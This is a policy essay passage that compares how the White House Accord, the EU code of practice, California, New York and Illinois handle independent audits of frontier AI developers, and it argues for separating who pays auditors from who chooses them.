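On September 29, 2026, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. According to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), each company must have internal controls, an internal team that checks them, and an "independent external auditor or evaluator" that assesses whether they are "operating as intended". An independent board committee receives the reports.

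The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), and Trump told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. Desai objects that the Accord does not define independence, reviewers' qualifications, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same promise with reviews of very different quality. A company could also easily meet the standard with inadequate controls, because controls designed to do little can still operate as intended.

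The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers that sign it have a simpler way to show that they comply with the AI Act. For models that pose a systemic risk, signatories must test the model themselves and also have qualified independent external evaluators test it. They can skip the external testing if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they looked early for qualified evaluators and could not appoint any. In the second case, they must account for the extra uncertainty when they judge the risk.

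The code's conditions for a qualified evaluator cover expertise, security and confidentiality. The developer appoints the evaluator, and nothing in those conditions requires anyone else to pay. The exception for developers that search and fail to find an evaluator is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but the developer runs that search itself. As of January 2026, Brundage and colleagues listed Meta and the Chinese developers as notable companies that had not signed the code.

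California's SB 53 requires disclosure rather than review. Large developers must describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and, when releasing a new frontier model, report how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer could apparently comply by reporting very little involvement. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required annual audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, largely follows SB 53. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), New York initially passed a requirement similar to Illinois's audit rule, but the final law omits it.

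Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of frontier developers when its governor signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* in July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that from 2028 a frontier developer with over $500 million in annual revenue must hire an independent third party to audit its compliance every year. The auditor must understand frontier AI safety and report each way the developer failed to comply.

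The Act requires the developer to give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it publishes, according to Wilson Sonsini. DLA Piper (2026) notes that other provisions protect the auditor's independence. But because the Act has the developer "retain" the auditor, the developer chooses the auditor and presumably pays for the audit. The developer also writes the safety framework that the auditor checks, so a company with a weak framework could pass.

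Illinois officials may not learn everything the auditor found. The developer has 30 days to publish a redacted report and send it to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. DLA Piper points out that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted version, although the developer must keep a copy for years. The penalties are also small for companies of this size. A developer that skipped the audit would risk a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million for each later violation. Brundage and colleagues think an AAL-2 audit costs about $1 million.

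| Rule | Does it demand outside review? | What it says about independence | May the developer choose and pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Yes, but only as a voluntary promise | Uses the word without defining it | Yes |
| EU code of practice | Yes, for signatories, with exceptions | Evaluators must be independent, external and qualified | It chooses; the code does not bar it from paying |
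| California's SB 53 | No, only disclosure | Sets no test for reviewers | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act | No, only disclosure | Sets no test for reviewers | Yes |
| Illinois's Act | Yes, every year from 2028 | Auditor must be independent and competent | It retains the auditor |

Lawmakers can define independence more precisely. Cooley (2026) compares Illinois's audits with those the EU's Digital Services Act requires of very large online platforms. These platforms also hire and pay their own auditors, but an auditor must not have sold the platform related services in the year before the audit and must promise not to in the year after. The auditor cannot audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row or charge a fee that depends on the result. The rule about related services could disqualify an AI reviewer whose employer also sells the developer's products.

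### Whether to start with the developer's money

Stanciuc reports that Anthropic's reason for paying Accenture now is that no better source of funding exists yet. A developer that waited for pooled funding might have no embedded evaluators for years. Illinois will not require its first audits until 2028, and developers will have trained several more generations of models by then.

Starting now also gives reviewers practice. Nobody can yet write a sensible exam for frontier AI auditors, because so few people have done the job. Illinois requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but Brundage and colleagues found no generally accepted criteria detailed enough for frontier AI. Reviewers can learn from early reviews which records matter and what to ask for, even if the developer pays them.

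The argument against a temporary arrangement is that it may become permanent. The Accord says that it "may make sense" to turn its promises into law over time, but each signatory that hires a reviewer will make such a law look less urgent. The reviewers will also have a financial interest in keeping the arrangement. Credit rating agencies, for example, continued to charge issuers even after the financial crisis.

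Legislators can reform an established system, as Congress did when it passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and took the power to appoint auditors away from management. But Congress acted only after Enron collapsed, and an AI disaster large enough to cause a similar reform might be much worse than the loss of a company.

The case for starting now supports having developers pay the reviewer more strongly than it supports giving them the other three powers. Developers may be the only people with enough money ready today, but they do not also need to choose the reviewer or be able to dismiss it. A developer could put three years of fees into an account it cannot withdraw from, and let a university or another outside body choose the reviewer and decide whether it stays. This can be done by contract, without a new law.

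Illinois could do something similar for everyone its Act covers. The state can already charge large developers a shared fee to cover the cost of administering the law. Before 2028, legislators could add the cost of the audits to that fee and have the state's emergency management agency assign the auditors. The agency may not know much about AI, but assigning qualified firms at random is much easier than auditing a frontier developer.
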